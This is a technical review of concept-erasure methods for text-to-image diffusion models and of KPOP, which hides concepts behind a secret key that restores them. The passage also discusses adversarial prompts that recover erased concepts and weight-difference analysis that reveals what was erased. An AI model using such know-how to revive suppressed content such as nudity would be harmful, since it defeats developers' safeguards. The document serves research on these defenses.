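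Every target in the UCE formula is the old matrix $W$ applied to some text vector, so $W$ factors out on the left, leaving $W' = WA$. The matrix $A$ is the same for every layer because it depends only on the concepts and the text vectors they are mapped to. UCE thus amounts to passing the text through a single linear map before applying the old projections. If that map can be inverted, one vector restores the concept's old keys and values in all layers at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether an actual prompt can make the text encoder produce that vector. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) extends UCE with a method called RECE, which looks for inputs that still produce the erased concept and erases those too.

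The edit also leaves a record of its target. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$W' - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.75 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this difference by the erased input gives a vector of length 1.41, compared with 0.49 for the unprotected neighbour and zero for the preserved input. Someone with both sets of weights can therefore check a list of words to see which one the edit affects most. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a much more elaborate version of this idea. Their program compares an edited model with its public base model and identifies the erased concepts in seconds, without generating a picture or needing information about which erasure method the developer used. It assumes that the concepts appear in its vocabulary. If a developer quietly erased a few private individuals at their request, the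 edit itself could reveal who they were.

### Making the concept itself unlikely

Unlike the methods described so far, which all give the concept's prompt a new target, gradient ascent only raises the model's ordinary denoising loss on pictures of the concept. This makes the model worse at generating those pictures.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A loss that training lowers has a floor, but a loss that training raises can grow without limit and take the rest of the model with it. Kumari and colleagues tried a capped version as a baseline:

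$$\min_{\theta'} \; \max\!\left(1 - L(x_e, c_e),\, 0\right) + \lambda\,\|\theta' - \theta\|$$

Here $x_e$ is a picture of the concept and $L$ is the denoising loss. Once $L$ reaches 1, the first term no longer changes the weights. If $L$ is the average squared error per entry, a loss of 1 is about the error of a network that always predicts zero. The second term keeps the weights near their old values. Even with both safeguards, closely related concepts deteriorated more than under Concept Ablation.

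*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* uses a simpler version that reverses the sign of the training loss. Lu and colleagues trained on 500 pictures per concept and limited the damage by stopping early, after 60 steps for most concepts and 10 for garbage trucks and English springer spaniels. This large difference suggests that gradient ascent is hard to apply without watching the results closely.

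Task vectors avoid the missing floor by going in the opposite direction first. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept, records how the weights changed, and subtracts that change from the base model:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \beta\tau$$

The vector $\tau$ has one entry for every weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the subtraction. If fine-tuning took only one tiny step, subtracting the change would be identical to a step of gradient ascent on the same data. Over hundreds of steps, the two methods give different results because fine-tuning can converge.

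Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, adopted this technique because they suspected that ESD depended too much on the concept's name. They found that ESD blocked only inputs close to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and that inputs further away could still produce the style. They fine-tune the denoiser on pictures of the concept with an empty caption instead of its name, so $\tau$ records a change in what the model draws regardless of the prompt.

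Researchers searched almost exhaustively for prompts that recover an erased concept in a toy model, which they had trained to draw handwritten digits from "prompts" of eight numbers. They erased the digit 0 in two ways, either fine-tuning the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0 or subtracting a task vector. They then tried every point on grids covering the prompt space, with up to about 1.7 million prompts in the finest grid. After fine-tuning, some prompts on a fairly coarse grid still produced a 0 with very high probability. After the task-vector edit, the probability stayed much lower on every grid they searched. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the toy model is much simpler than Stable Diffusion.

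The practical problem on Stable Diffusion is choosing the edit strength $\beta$. A value just large enough to stop the concept's name from producing the concept may still let other inputs produce it, while larger values affect unrelated concepts. Pham and colleagues collect 100 varied input vectors that make the base model draw the concept, and use them to test each candidate value. They also found that leaving some blocks of the denoiser unedited preserves more of the model. Lu and colleagues settled on a strength of 1.75, which goes further than undoing the fine-tuning. Earlier work on classifiers and language models had used values between 0 and 1.

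### Which methods avoid and which destroy?

The formulas suggest a way to group the methods, and experiments by Lu and colleagues mostly support it. They compared what each edited model draws in place of the erased concept, and measured how far its pictures moved from the originals as the edit got stronger. For gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance kept growing roughly in proportion to the edit's strength. It levelled off for both forms of ESD, as one would expect if the pictures had reached what the model draws without a prompt.

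| Method | What it aims for when given the concept | Weights it changes | Provisional type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | The reversed effect of the prompt | Cross-attention layers | Avoidance |
| ESD-u | The reversed effect of the prompt | All other layers of the denoiser | Avoidance |
| Concept Ablation | The anchor's prediction | Usually $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Avoidance (inferred from its loss) |
| UCE | The destination's keys and values | $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Avoidance |
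| Gradient ascent | A high denoising error | No restriction in the loss | Destruction |
| Task vectors | The opposite of learning the concept | The denoiser, or some of its blocks | Destruction |

Lu and colleagues didn't test Concept Ablation. It belongs with the avoidance methods because its loss redirects a prompt and doesn't train the model to forget what Grumpy Cat looks like.

The ESD-u row is the most debatable. Lu and colleagues group ESD-u with ESD-x and UCE because traces of the concept reappeared under several kinds of probe. But ESD-u edits layers that help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word, so one might expect it to damage the concept itself. The training objective seems to matter more here than which weights are edited, though ESD-u did resist some probes better than ESD-x.

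A method's loss formula may not show how it changes the model. Gradient ascent's loss includes the concept's prompt, just as ESD's does, so it might only have weakened the link between the word and the picture. It counts as destruction because of how the edited model behaved. Task vectors are also hard to classify. A model edited this way resisted searches for a working input, yet it could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. STEREO, a hardened method that searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them, gave similarly mixed results. The evidence supports little more than saying that both methods lean towards destruction.

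### Erasing many concepts

A company that erases artists on request can damage the whole model if it erases too many. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues tested this with a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. With 100 erased, general picture quality was close to the base model's (an FID of 15.09, against 14.49). With 500 erased, the FID was 72.40 and the model had plainly broken down.

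The two-dimensional example suggests part of the reason, since sending two inputs to the same output flattens the space by one dimension. Sending 500 artists to "art" pushes the edit toward flattening hundreds of the 768 dimensions in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 token vector. Gandikota and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for a collapse somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists.

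MACE (2024) trains a separate LoRA for each concept, then merges them into the model with a closed-form calculation. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small correction to a large weight matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices so that it needs few parameters. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but training one LoRA per concept takes a lot of computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that another method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once. These counts aren't directly comparable, because an edit can be much smaller than an erasure and researchers differ in how much damage to the model they accept.

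Requests also tend to arrive over months, and erasing concepts one after another is harder than erasing them together. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE) reports that ESD damaged the model more when it was run artist by artist, so the paper's comparison trained ESD on a random mixture of names instead. Each run of ESD has a loss for the current concept only, so nothing stops it from disturbing what earlier runs did. By October 2026 this had become a research problem of its own. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) addresses the interference between successive edits. One method in its experiments adds a term to Concept Ablation that uses 200 auxiliary prompts to constrain each new update.

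A method can evidently erase several concepts well when each is tested alone, yet fail to keep them out of a picture when a prompt asks for several at once. Earlier benchmarks checked one concept per picture because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL struggle to put three named characters into one scene. FLUX.1 can draw such scenes. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) built a benchmark of about 28,000 prompts that each ask for two or three erased concepts. On pairs of cartoon characters, their own method had an erasure success rate of 55%, compared with 29% for MACE, which they had adapted to FLUX.1, and 4% for EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX.1.

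### Erasing concepts from transformer models

The older methods need adapting for FLUX.1, which has no separate cross-attention layers and predicts a velocity instead of noise.

The change to velocities is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its FLUX experiments on the ground that ESD works on predicted noise and is therefore incompatible. But the conversion is short. On the straight path between a clean latent $x$ and noise $\epsilon$, the noisy array is $z_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, and so the velocity is

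$$v = \epsilon - x = \frac{\epsilon - z_t}{1 - t}$$

Subtracting the velocity predicted without text from the velocity predicted with text cancels $z_t$ and leaves the difference in predicted noise, divided by $1-t$. A reversed difference therefore means the same thing in models that predict velocity as in models that predict noise, and ESD's target can be used with $v$ in place of $\epsilon$.

EraseAnything uses a target of this kind, as *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) explains in its summary of the method. Ko and colleagues follow the same recipe when they erase a single concept:

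$$L_{\text{erase}} = \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|v_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e, t) - v_{\text{target}}\|^2\,\right] + \lambda_2\,\|F_e\|$$

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_\theta(z_t, t) - \eta\left[v_\theta(z_t, c_e, t) - v_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The first term is the ESD loss with velocities. In the second, $F_e$ contains the attention weights for the concept's tokens, and minimizing it stops the image from attending to those words. FLUX.1 has about 12 billion parameters, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026), so retraining them all for every concept would take a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues freeze them and train a LoRA on the text-side query and key projections of the joint attention layers. These projections are the nearest equivalent of the cross-attention matrices in older models, although they include queries and omit values.

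Training alternates between this loss and a second one meant to protect everything else. Part of the second loss is the ordinary training objective on other material. The other part makes the attention features of synonyms less similar to those of the erased word and more similar to those of irrelevant words, which should stop someone from recovering the concept by using a synonym in the prompt.

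Closed-form editing needs less adaptation. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* found that UCE suppressed most objects on FLUX within a few seconds, but that a classifier still recognised some churches and petrol pumps. The paper suggests that a direct linear edit may not capture the geometry of the velocity field, which is plausible but not yet established.

Other methods change the training signal or apply erasure to other kinds of models. Liu and Mu (2025), in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, randomly clip units from the learned embedding and train the model to tell the clipped versions apart. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as optimising a reward, and still includes ESD as a baseline. *EraseAnything++* extends erasure to video and tests it on the video generator Open-Sora.

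Some recent methods for FLUX don't produce a permanently edited model. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) finds the direction in the velocity field that separates a concept from a harmless anchor, and corrects the picture during generation whenever it moves in that direction. MOSAIC trains a LoRA for each concept but never merges them. At each early step, it runs the base model and the edited versions, compares their velocities to locate each concept in the picture, and uses the edited velocity only in that region. This is probably why it works better on crowded scenes. But because the comparison requires the base model, anyone who downloads the whole system can run the base model alone.

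## How does a keyed prompt hide a concept and restore it?

Hiding a concept deliberately creates an input that still produces it, whereas any such input left after ordinary erasure is unintended. Bui and colleagues' method, KPOP (from "knowledge transfer and removal with prompt"), edits Stable Diffusion so that the word "church" yields a neutral picture. The same training run also produces a block of numbers that brings churches back when it is fed to the model along with the word.

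KPOP builds on the simplest form of erasure. Let $c_e$ be the encoded name of the concept and $c_n$ an encoded neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. The developer trains the edited weights $\theta'$ to minimize $\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n)\|^2$, so that "church" produces what the base model would draw for "a photo". Bui (2024) calls this the naive approach in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a set of slides about the method. It erases well, but it doesn't protect other concepts, and related concepts depend on many of the same weights. KPOP addresses this problem with prompt tuning, a technique researchers use to adapt a language model to a new task by training a few extra input vectors.

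### Two alternating stages

Training starts with a copy of the base model, $\theta'_0 = \theta$, and an initial learnable prompt $\mathbf{p}_0$. Each iteration $i$ then changes the prompt and the weights in turn. The transfer stage changes only the prompt:

$$\min_{\mathbf{p}\,:\,\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_i\| \le \rho_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_e \in E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'_i}(c_e, \mathbf{p}) - \epsilon_\theta(c_e)\|^2\,\right]$$

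$E$ is the set of concepts to hide. The target is the noise that the frozen base model predicts for "church". The edited model receives the word together with $\mathbf{p}$, and training adjusts $\mathbf{p}$ to bring the edited model's prediction closer to the target. The bound $\rho_p$ keeps the new prompt near the old one, and in practice training takes a single gradient step.

The removal stage keeps the new prompt fixed and changes the weights, again with one small step:

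$$\min_{\theta'\,:\,\|\theta'-\theta'_i\| \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{c_e \in E}\Big[\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_n)\|^2}_{L_1} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e, \mathbf{p}_{i+1}) - \epsilon_\theta(c_e)\|^2}_{L_2}\Big]$$

$L_1$, the naive objective, trains the model to produce a neutral picture from the concept's name alone. $L_2$ keeps the model's prediction for the name plus the keyed prompt close to the base model's prediction for the concept.

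In the first iteration the word "church" still produces churches, so $\mathbf{p}$ only has to avoid disturbing the output. Each removal step then weakens the word's effect a little, and the next transfer step adjusts $\mathbf{p}$ to compensate. The transfer stage is much like textual inversion, except that KPOP takes its target from the base model instead of photographs. In effect, the developer repeatedly searches for a prompt that recovers the concept from a partly erased model, and $L_2$ then trains the model to keep responding to that prompt.

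$L_2$ also limits side effects. Many weights would make $L_1$ small, but some of them would ruin other concepts. $L_2$ excludes those that can no longer generate a church even with the keyed prompt. TIME, the earlier closed-form method, penalises changes to the weights, whereas $L_2$ penalises changes to the output, so weights that hardly affect the output can change freely. But $L_1$ and $L_2$ contain only the hidden concepts, so any protection they give to other concepts, such as dogs, is indirect.

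In the gradient step for the weights, both the paper and the slides give the target in the second term as $\epsilon_\theta(c_n)$ instead of $\epsilon_\theta(c_e)$, which looks like a misprint. As written, this step would train the model to draw a neutral picture both with and without the key, so the key would restore nothing. This section uses the objective that fits the reported results.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much $L_2$ counts relative to $L_1$. A simplified case shows why it matters. Suppose the prompt had no effect on the network at all. The model would then have to serve two targets with one prediction, and the best compromise would be

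$$\frac{\epsilon_\theta(c_n) + \lambda\,\epsilon_\theta(c_e)}{1 + \lambda}$$

This blend is 99% neutral at $\lambda = 0.01$, half neutral and half church at $\lambda = 1$, and 91% church at $\lambda = 10$. A working prompt lets the network tell the two cases apart and do better than this blend, but a large $\lambda$ would probably still leave the concept partly visible without the key.

### What the key consists of

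The key is a block of numbers that nobody types in, and no program checks whether it is correct. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes every text prompt as 77 rows of 768 numbers, padding short prompts to that length. The key's rows are the same width, but there are $k$ times as many. At the default $k = 10$, it has 770 rows, or 591,360 numbers, which take up about 2.4 megabytes at standard precision.

The developer publishes the edited weights and withholds the key $\mathbf{p}$, a block of numbers. To restore a concept, someone needs the key and a small change to the cross-attention code to insert it. They also have to name the concept in the prompt, such as "church", because training always paired the key with the name. One key works for every concept in the set $E$, so a developer who hides churches and parachutes together can't use it to give a customer only the churches.

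By default, KPOP joins the key to the text, placing its rows after the text's rows before the layer computes keys and values (in the attention sense):

$$K = W_K\,[c;\,\mathbf{p}], \qquad V = W_V\,[c;\,\mathbf{p}]$$

The softmax then spreads each location's attention over all the rows. Because the output is a weighted average of values, it splits into two parts:

$$O = a\,O_c + (1-a)\,O_{\mathbf{p}}, \qquad a = \frac{S_c}{S_c + S_{\mathbf{p}}}$$

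$O_c$ is the layer's output for the text alone, and $O_{\mathbf{p}}$ is its output for the key alone. $S_c$ and $S_{\mathbf{p}}$ are the sums of the exponentiated attention scores over the text's rows and the key's rows, respectively. If the key's rows scored about as high as the text's rows, the text's share at $k = 10$ would be one eleventh. A key with high scores can therefore almost replace the text at that layer.

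If $\mathbf{p}$ consists of copies of $c$, the two parts are equal and the layer's output doesn't change. So for a single concept, before any editing, copies of the concept's own encoding would solve the transfer stage perfectly. This may help explain why the prompt, which acts as the key, comes to resemble the concept it unlocks. In a run that hid nudity, Bui and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between the prompt and several encoded phrases. The prompt resembled none of them at the start, but during training it moved towards "nudity" and even more towards "a nude person", while staying unrelated to "a person" and "a face".

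The alternative is to add the key to the text, row by row:

$$K = W_K\,(c + \mathbf{p}), \qquad V = W_V\,(c + \mathbf{p})$$

Adding the key to the text embedding changes both how much attention each token receives and the value it contributes, which ties the key more closely to the text. But an added key must have the same shape as the embedding, so it is limited to 77 rows.

A developer who joins the key must also choose where it enters the network. The default is the middle block of the U-Net, where the representation of the picture is smallest. This block contains only one of the network's 16 cross-attention layers, and the other 15 receive the plain text whether or not the user has the key. Within a single denoising step, the half of the U-Net that shrinks its input has already run when the key enters, so the key can affect only the middle block and the half that enlarges the representation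 again.

Bui and colleagues left two other designs for later. One would compute the key from the text with a learned function. The other would attach the key to a made-up word in the text encoder's embedding table, as textual inversion does, making it much more like a password that someone could type.

### Hiding and restoring five objects at once

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes that includes churches, cassette players and French horns. Bui and colleagues suppressed five classes together, whereas earlier work had mostly erased one at a time. They preserved the other five, and repeated this with four different selections. Each edit took 1,000 training steps. They generated 500 pictures per class and ran a ResNet-50 classifier on them.

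The erasing success rate (ESR) is the share of pictures of suppressed classes in which the classifier misses the object. In ESR-1, a miss means the object isn't the classifier's top prediction. ESR-5 is stricter, because the object must be absent from the top five.

| Method | ESR-1 | ESR-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| UCE | 100% | 100% |
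| KPOP, preserved classes known | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| KPOP, preserved classes unknown | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The base model has no concepts suppressed, so its row shows how much the classifier's own misses inflate ESR-1. The five classes give 2,500 pictures, so KPOP's 99.2% means that the classifier's top prediction still named the suppressed object in about 20 of them. UCE suppressed the objects completely, so the case for KPOP has to rest on its other features. Specifying which classes to preserve during training has almost no effect on suppression but a large effect on the preserved classes.

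*Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts* (Bui, Doan and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes recovering hidden concepts a central aim. The other methods in the table are not designed to allow recovery. The earlier version of the paper illustrates recovery with pictures of cassette players, trucks and churches, generated by the same edited models with and without the key.

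Examples like these show that the key can restore an object, but not how often it does. Running the classifier on many pictures made with the key would measure this, and the results could be compared with the base model's 78.0% for the top prediction and 97.6% for the top five. This test would be less strict than $L_2$, which is meant to reproduce the base model's prediction, because any recognisable church would count. A test closer to $L_2$ would start both models from the same noise and compare the two pictures directly.

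According to Bui and colleagues, a larger $\lambda$ makes the restored pictures more similar to the originals. The examples they describe use $\lambda = 1$, ten times the default, and at that setting the hidden objects also appear more often for people who don't have the key.

They also examined the edited model with DAAM, a tool that maps which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influenced. In the base model, most of the maps for "cassette player" centred on the cassette player. After the edit, they were scattered over the whole picture, while the maps for "English springer", a preserved concept, still centred on the dog's body. This scattering is what avoidance should produce, since the word no longer guides what the model draws. The maps alone couldn't rule out that the concept had been destroyed, but the same weights draw cassette players again when given the key, which shows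 that it hadn't.

### What the settings change

The size and position of the key affect how well the model suppresses a concept even for people who never use the key, because the weights are trained to satisfy $L_1$ and $L_2$ at once. A prompt with more capacity can probably meet $L_2$ while relying less on the concept's name, which leaves the weights freer to neutralise the name.

To test the settings, Bui and colleagues hid cassette players, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and French horns. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered most. ESR-5 was 96.8% at $\lambda = 0.01$, 80.6% at $\lambda = 1$ and only about 40% at $\lambda = 10$, where the classifier still found the hidden object in roughly 60% of the pictures made without the key. As the compromise formula suggests, hiding weakens as $\lambda$ rises, which Bui and colleagues explain by noting that a large $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer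 to where they started. They chose 0.1 as the default. A developer might raise it so that the key restores pictures more faithfully, but this would weaken the hiding.

The other settings had smaller effects. The last column below comes from a separate edit to hide nudity. It shows the share of the 4,703 I2P pictures in which NudeNet detected an exposed body part at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

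| Key | ESR-1 | ESR-5 | Nudity detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the text | 96.40% | 92.32% | 1.7% |
| Joined, $k=1$ | 98.60% | 96.04% | 2.17% |
| Joined, $k=10$ (default) | 98.84% | 95.48% | 2.0% or 1.70% |
| Joined, $k=100$ | 99.68% | 97.08% | 1.15% |
| Joined, $k=200$ | 99.60% | 96.80% | 1.49% |
| Joined, $k=10$, middle and enlarging blocks | 99.64% | 97.92% | not reported |
| Joined, $k=10$, all cross-attention layers | 99.65% | 98.36% | not reported |

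Raising $k$ from 1 to 100 increases ESR-1 by 1.08 percentage points, or 27 pictures out of 2,500. The results have no error ranges, and ESR-5 dips at $k = 10$, so the gain for objects could be partly noise. The effect on nudity is more convincing, because the number of flagged pictures falls from about 102 to 54. Raising $k$ beyond 100 brings no further benefit. Bui and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which spreads attention more thinly as the key grows and makes it harder for the layer to concentrate on the rows that matter.

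Joining beat adding on objects by 2.44 points in ESR-1, but the keys also differed in length and placement. The added key had 77 rows and reached every cross-attention layer, while the joined key had 770 rows and reached only the middle block. A joined key of 77 rows in the middle block still scored 98.60%, and a joined key in all the layers scored 99.65%, against 96.40% for the added key. Joining therefore seems to suppress these objects better, and its advantage doesn't depend on the longer key.

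On nudity, the paper's text and Table 5 disagree. According to the text, joining has a detection rate 0.3 points lower than adding, but the table gives 1.7% for adding and 2.0% for joining. Bui's slides have the same figures. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two entries. Joining with $k = 10$ is the default setting, which appears again in the same table with identical results for objects but a detection rate of 1.70%. The main nudity experiment also gives 1.70% for the default method at the same threshold. If the entries are swapped, the text is right and joining is better on both tests, but the difference on nudity is only about 14 pictures in 4,703.

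Inserting the key in more layers strengthened suppression slightly but also damaged the preserved classes. Inserting it in every layer damaged them badly, so the default uses only the middle block.

### Nudity and artists' styles

To hide nudity, Bui and colleagues followed ESD-u and trained only the layers outside cross-attention. The key therefore enters through a cross-attention layer whose $W_K$ and $W_V$ are unchanged from the base model, and training has to make the edited layers around it respond differently when the key is present.

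They generated one picture for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and ran NudeNet at several confidence thresholds. A low threshold catches more nudity but also raises more false alarms. The figures are the percentages of pictures with at least one detection:

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 13.84 | 9.27 | 4.74 | 1.68 |
| UCE | 6.87 | 3.42 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
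| ESD | 5.32 | 2.36 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| KPOP | 3.95 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.0 |

KPOP had the lowest detection rate at every threshold, so its lead doesn't depend on which one is chosen. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector flagged about 186 of its pictures, compared with about 250 for ESD and 785 for the base model. KPOP also had the fewest detections of the most sensitive body parts and did worse than another method only on less sensitive ones, such as feet. The I2P prompts also cover violent and racist content, but NudeNet can't detect either, so these results apply only to nudity.

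For styles, Bui and colleagues chose Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, whose work text-to-image models are known to imitate. They used only the artists' names in training, then tested the model with long prompts specific to each artist, generating 200 pictures per artist. No reliable classifier for these styles existed, so they used the CLIP score (multiplied by 100 here). They also compared the edited model's pictures with the base model's using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

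On the hidden styles, KPOP had the best (lowest) CLIP score at 21.24, compared with 23.56 for ESD, 24.47 for UCE and 27.79 for Concept Ablation. Measured by LPIPS, KPOP's images changed more (0.79) than those of ESD (0.72) or UCE (0.74), but less than those of Concept Ablation (0.82).

It is unclear how much of this drop comes from losing the artist's style. The prompts describe a scene as well as naming an artist, and Bui and colleagues found that the base model's pictures for McKernan, Edlin and Eng matched the scene description better than the artist's name. An ideal edit would remove only the style, so the pictures should still match much of the prompt. The base model averages about 31.7 on full prompts for these four artists. If the 21.24 also comes from full prompts, the ten-point drop probably means that the edit altered the scenes as well as the style.

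The recovery examples of cassette players, trucks and churches are not evidence that the key also restores nudity or an artist's style. A prompt for an object can contain the name that the key was trained with, but many I2P prompts never mention nudity, and the artists' prompts include a name within a long description of something else. A key trained with a single word might therefore work less well for nudity or artists' styles.

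## What do erasing and hiding cost the rest of the model?

Bui and colleagues argue for hiding concepts partly on the grounds that permanent removal "can degrade model performance". Their measurements only partly support this, because hiding preserved other concepts well if the developer had named them in advance, but badly otherwise.

### Why the damage spreads

A diffusion model uses the same weights to help draw churches and castles, so an edit that changes one will often change the other. Edits can also spread through the encoded text. *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives the example of "man" and "woman", whose vectors overlap because both words go with faces and bodies, so erasing "man" makes the model worse at drawing women. In the two-dimensional example above, this kind of overlap moved an unprotected neighbour 35% as far as the erased concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*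 (2026) likewise attributes the damage from methods that edit the values in cross-attention to structure that the target shares with concepts a developer wants to keep.

Some overlaps are hard to foresee. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, with seven methods and then prompted the edited models for things whose names have CLIP vectors near Pikachu's, including bananas and lemons. The base model drew a banana in eight of ten pictures. Bananas appeared in six of ten after Unified Concept Editing (UCE), four after Concept Ablation, and two after Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Lemons fell from nine of ten to three after ESD. Ten pictures per word is a small sample, but all seven methods made both fruits rarer. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), methods that learn from reference pictures as well as text can also suppress unrelated things that share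 a shape or pose with the target.

If similarity explained most of the damage, a developer could predict it with little computation and protect the concepts at risk. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested this on an unusually large scale. Using three methods, they erased 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 kinds of scene one at a time, then had each of the 900 edited models draw the other 99 members of the erased concept's group. None of their four measures of similarity consistently predicted the damage well. One of the stronger correlations, for scenes, was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

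Similarity does help predict whether the closest neighbour will be badly affected. With one of the methods, the scene most similar to the erased one was among the five worst affected in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. The results for people and scenes are noisier than they should be, because a programming mistake made the pictures before and after the edit start from different noise. The mistake can't fully explain the weak predictions, though, because it didn't affect the dog breeds, and their closest neighbours were among the worst affected even less often than those of the scenes.

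### Does hiding cost less than erasing?

The best evidence comes from the Imagenette experiment, in which Bui and colleagues also checked the five classes they hadn't suppressed. The table gives the share of pictures of these preserved classes for which the classifier's top prediction was correct, averaged over four selections of classes.

| Method | Without a list of classes to preserve | With the list |
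|---|---|---|
| Base model (no edit) | 78.0% | – |
| ESD | 41.2% | not tested |
| Concept Ablation | 44.2% | not tested |
| UCE | 23.4% | 62.1% |
| Hiding (KPOP) | 26.6% | 75.3% |

The paper's caption and main text are inconsistent about which rows had the list. The caption must be right, because the 3.2-point lead over UCE given in the main text for the runs without a list is the difference between 26.6% and 23.4%.

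Without the list of concepts to preserve, KPOP's hiding method preserved less than two of the three erasure methods did. It beat the third, UCE, by less than the scores varied between selections. Adding the list raised KPOP's score by almost 49 points, so most of the advertised gain comes from telling the method what to preserve, and very little can come from the key alone. This is roughly as expected, since KPOP's training objective contains only the hidden concepts.

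The main comparison, 75.3% against ESD's 41.2%, is therefore between a method that was given the list of concepts to preserve and one that wasn't. Erasure can use such a list too. *A Concept is More Than a Word* includes a second term for preserving concepts in its general objective for erasure by fine-tuning. The missing experiment would add that term to ESD and Concept Ablation and rerun both on the same classes.

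UCE is the only erasure method in the table that was given the list, and KPOP beat it by 13 points. This is the best argument in the data for hiding, but it is weak because UCE's score has a standard deviation of 34.6 over only four selections. Three selections at about 79% and one at about 10% would produce that mean and spread, so a single bad selection could account for the whole difference. When the right class only had to be among the classifier's top five predictions, the two methods were nearly level, at 98.0% for KPOP and 96.0% for UCE.

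The five classes on the list were the same five that the classifier checked, so the 75.3% score shows only that KPOP can protect concepts a developer has thought of. Outside an experiment, a general-purpose image generator can draw far more things than anyone will list. For unlisted concepts closely related to the target, the 26.6% is probably a better guide.

The results for nudity and for artists' styles don't favour hiding much either. After suppressing nudity, the models had these FID scores on 30,000 everyday captions (lower is better):

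| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| UCE | 15.98 |
| Hiding (KPOP) | 16.73 |
| ESD | 17.14 |
| Concept Ablation | 20.76 |

UCE scored best on picture quality but also left more nudity in its pictures. KPOP, the hiding method, came second, 0.41 ahead of ESD. Two papers' scores for the same setting of Safe Latent Diffusion differ by 1.8, so I would call KPOP and ESD tied on picture quality. On the artists whose styles were supposed to survive, KPOP had the lowest CLIP score of the four methods (29.57, against 30.89 for UCE), though the scores of KPOP, ESD and Concept Ablation are too close to rank. KPOP's pictures also differed more from the base model's than those of UCE or ESD did.

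The developer can preserve the other classes somewhat better by changing the key. In separate tests that always hid the same five objects, 81.7% of pictures of the preserved classes were correct when the key entered only the middle block of the network, 75.7% when it also entered the enlarging blocks, and 59.0% when it entered every cross-attention layer. A very long key also did some harm. Giving the restoring term in the loss a thousand times more weight raised preservation only from 81.6% to about 86%, and by then the hidden objects were plainly visible to everyone.

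Hiding also makes the model somewhat worse at drawing the hidden concept, even with the key. The classifier's top prediction was correct for 71.5% of pictures of the hidden classes made with the key, compared with 78.0% for the base model. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 95.3% of pictures, compared with 97.6% for the base model. A customer who pays for access to the hidden classes would therefore get almost what the base model offers.

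### Thorough erasure costs more

In KPOP's experiment without the list, UCE and KPOP suppressed the target objects most completely but also did the most damage to the other classes. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* found a similar pattern across seven methods. STEREO and gradient ascent were, on the whole, the best at resisting attempts to recover the erased concept, but they preserved unrelated concepts least well. A classifier recognised the unrelated concepts in 52.8% of pictures after STEREO and 52.2% after gradient ascent, compared with 60.4% after task vectors, 70% to 72% after RECE (the extension of UCE) and both versions of ESD, and 75.0% after UCE.

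The trade-off between robustness and preserving unrelated concepts varies between methods. ESD-u preserved them about as well as ESD-x (70.4% against 71.3%) but was much more resistant to searches for inputs that bring back the erased concept.

Still, there is reason to expect that some trade-off will remain. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tests edited models with prompts that describe a concept's usual surroundings without naming it. In CLIP's vector space, these prompts lie close to prompts that do name it. For a church, the surroundings might be a steeple, a graveyard and a village green. A prompt describing them may still produce a church if the edit changes only what the word "church" does, but an edit that also covers the surroundings will affect chapels and village greens. The paper attributes both recovery through context and damage to neighbouring concepts to the same entanglement.

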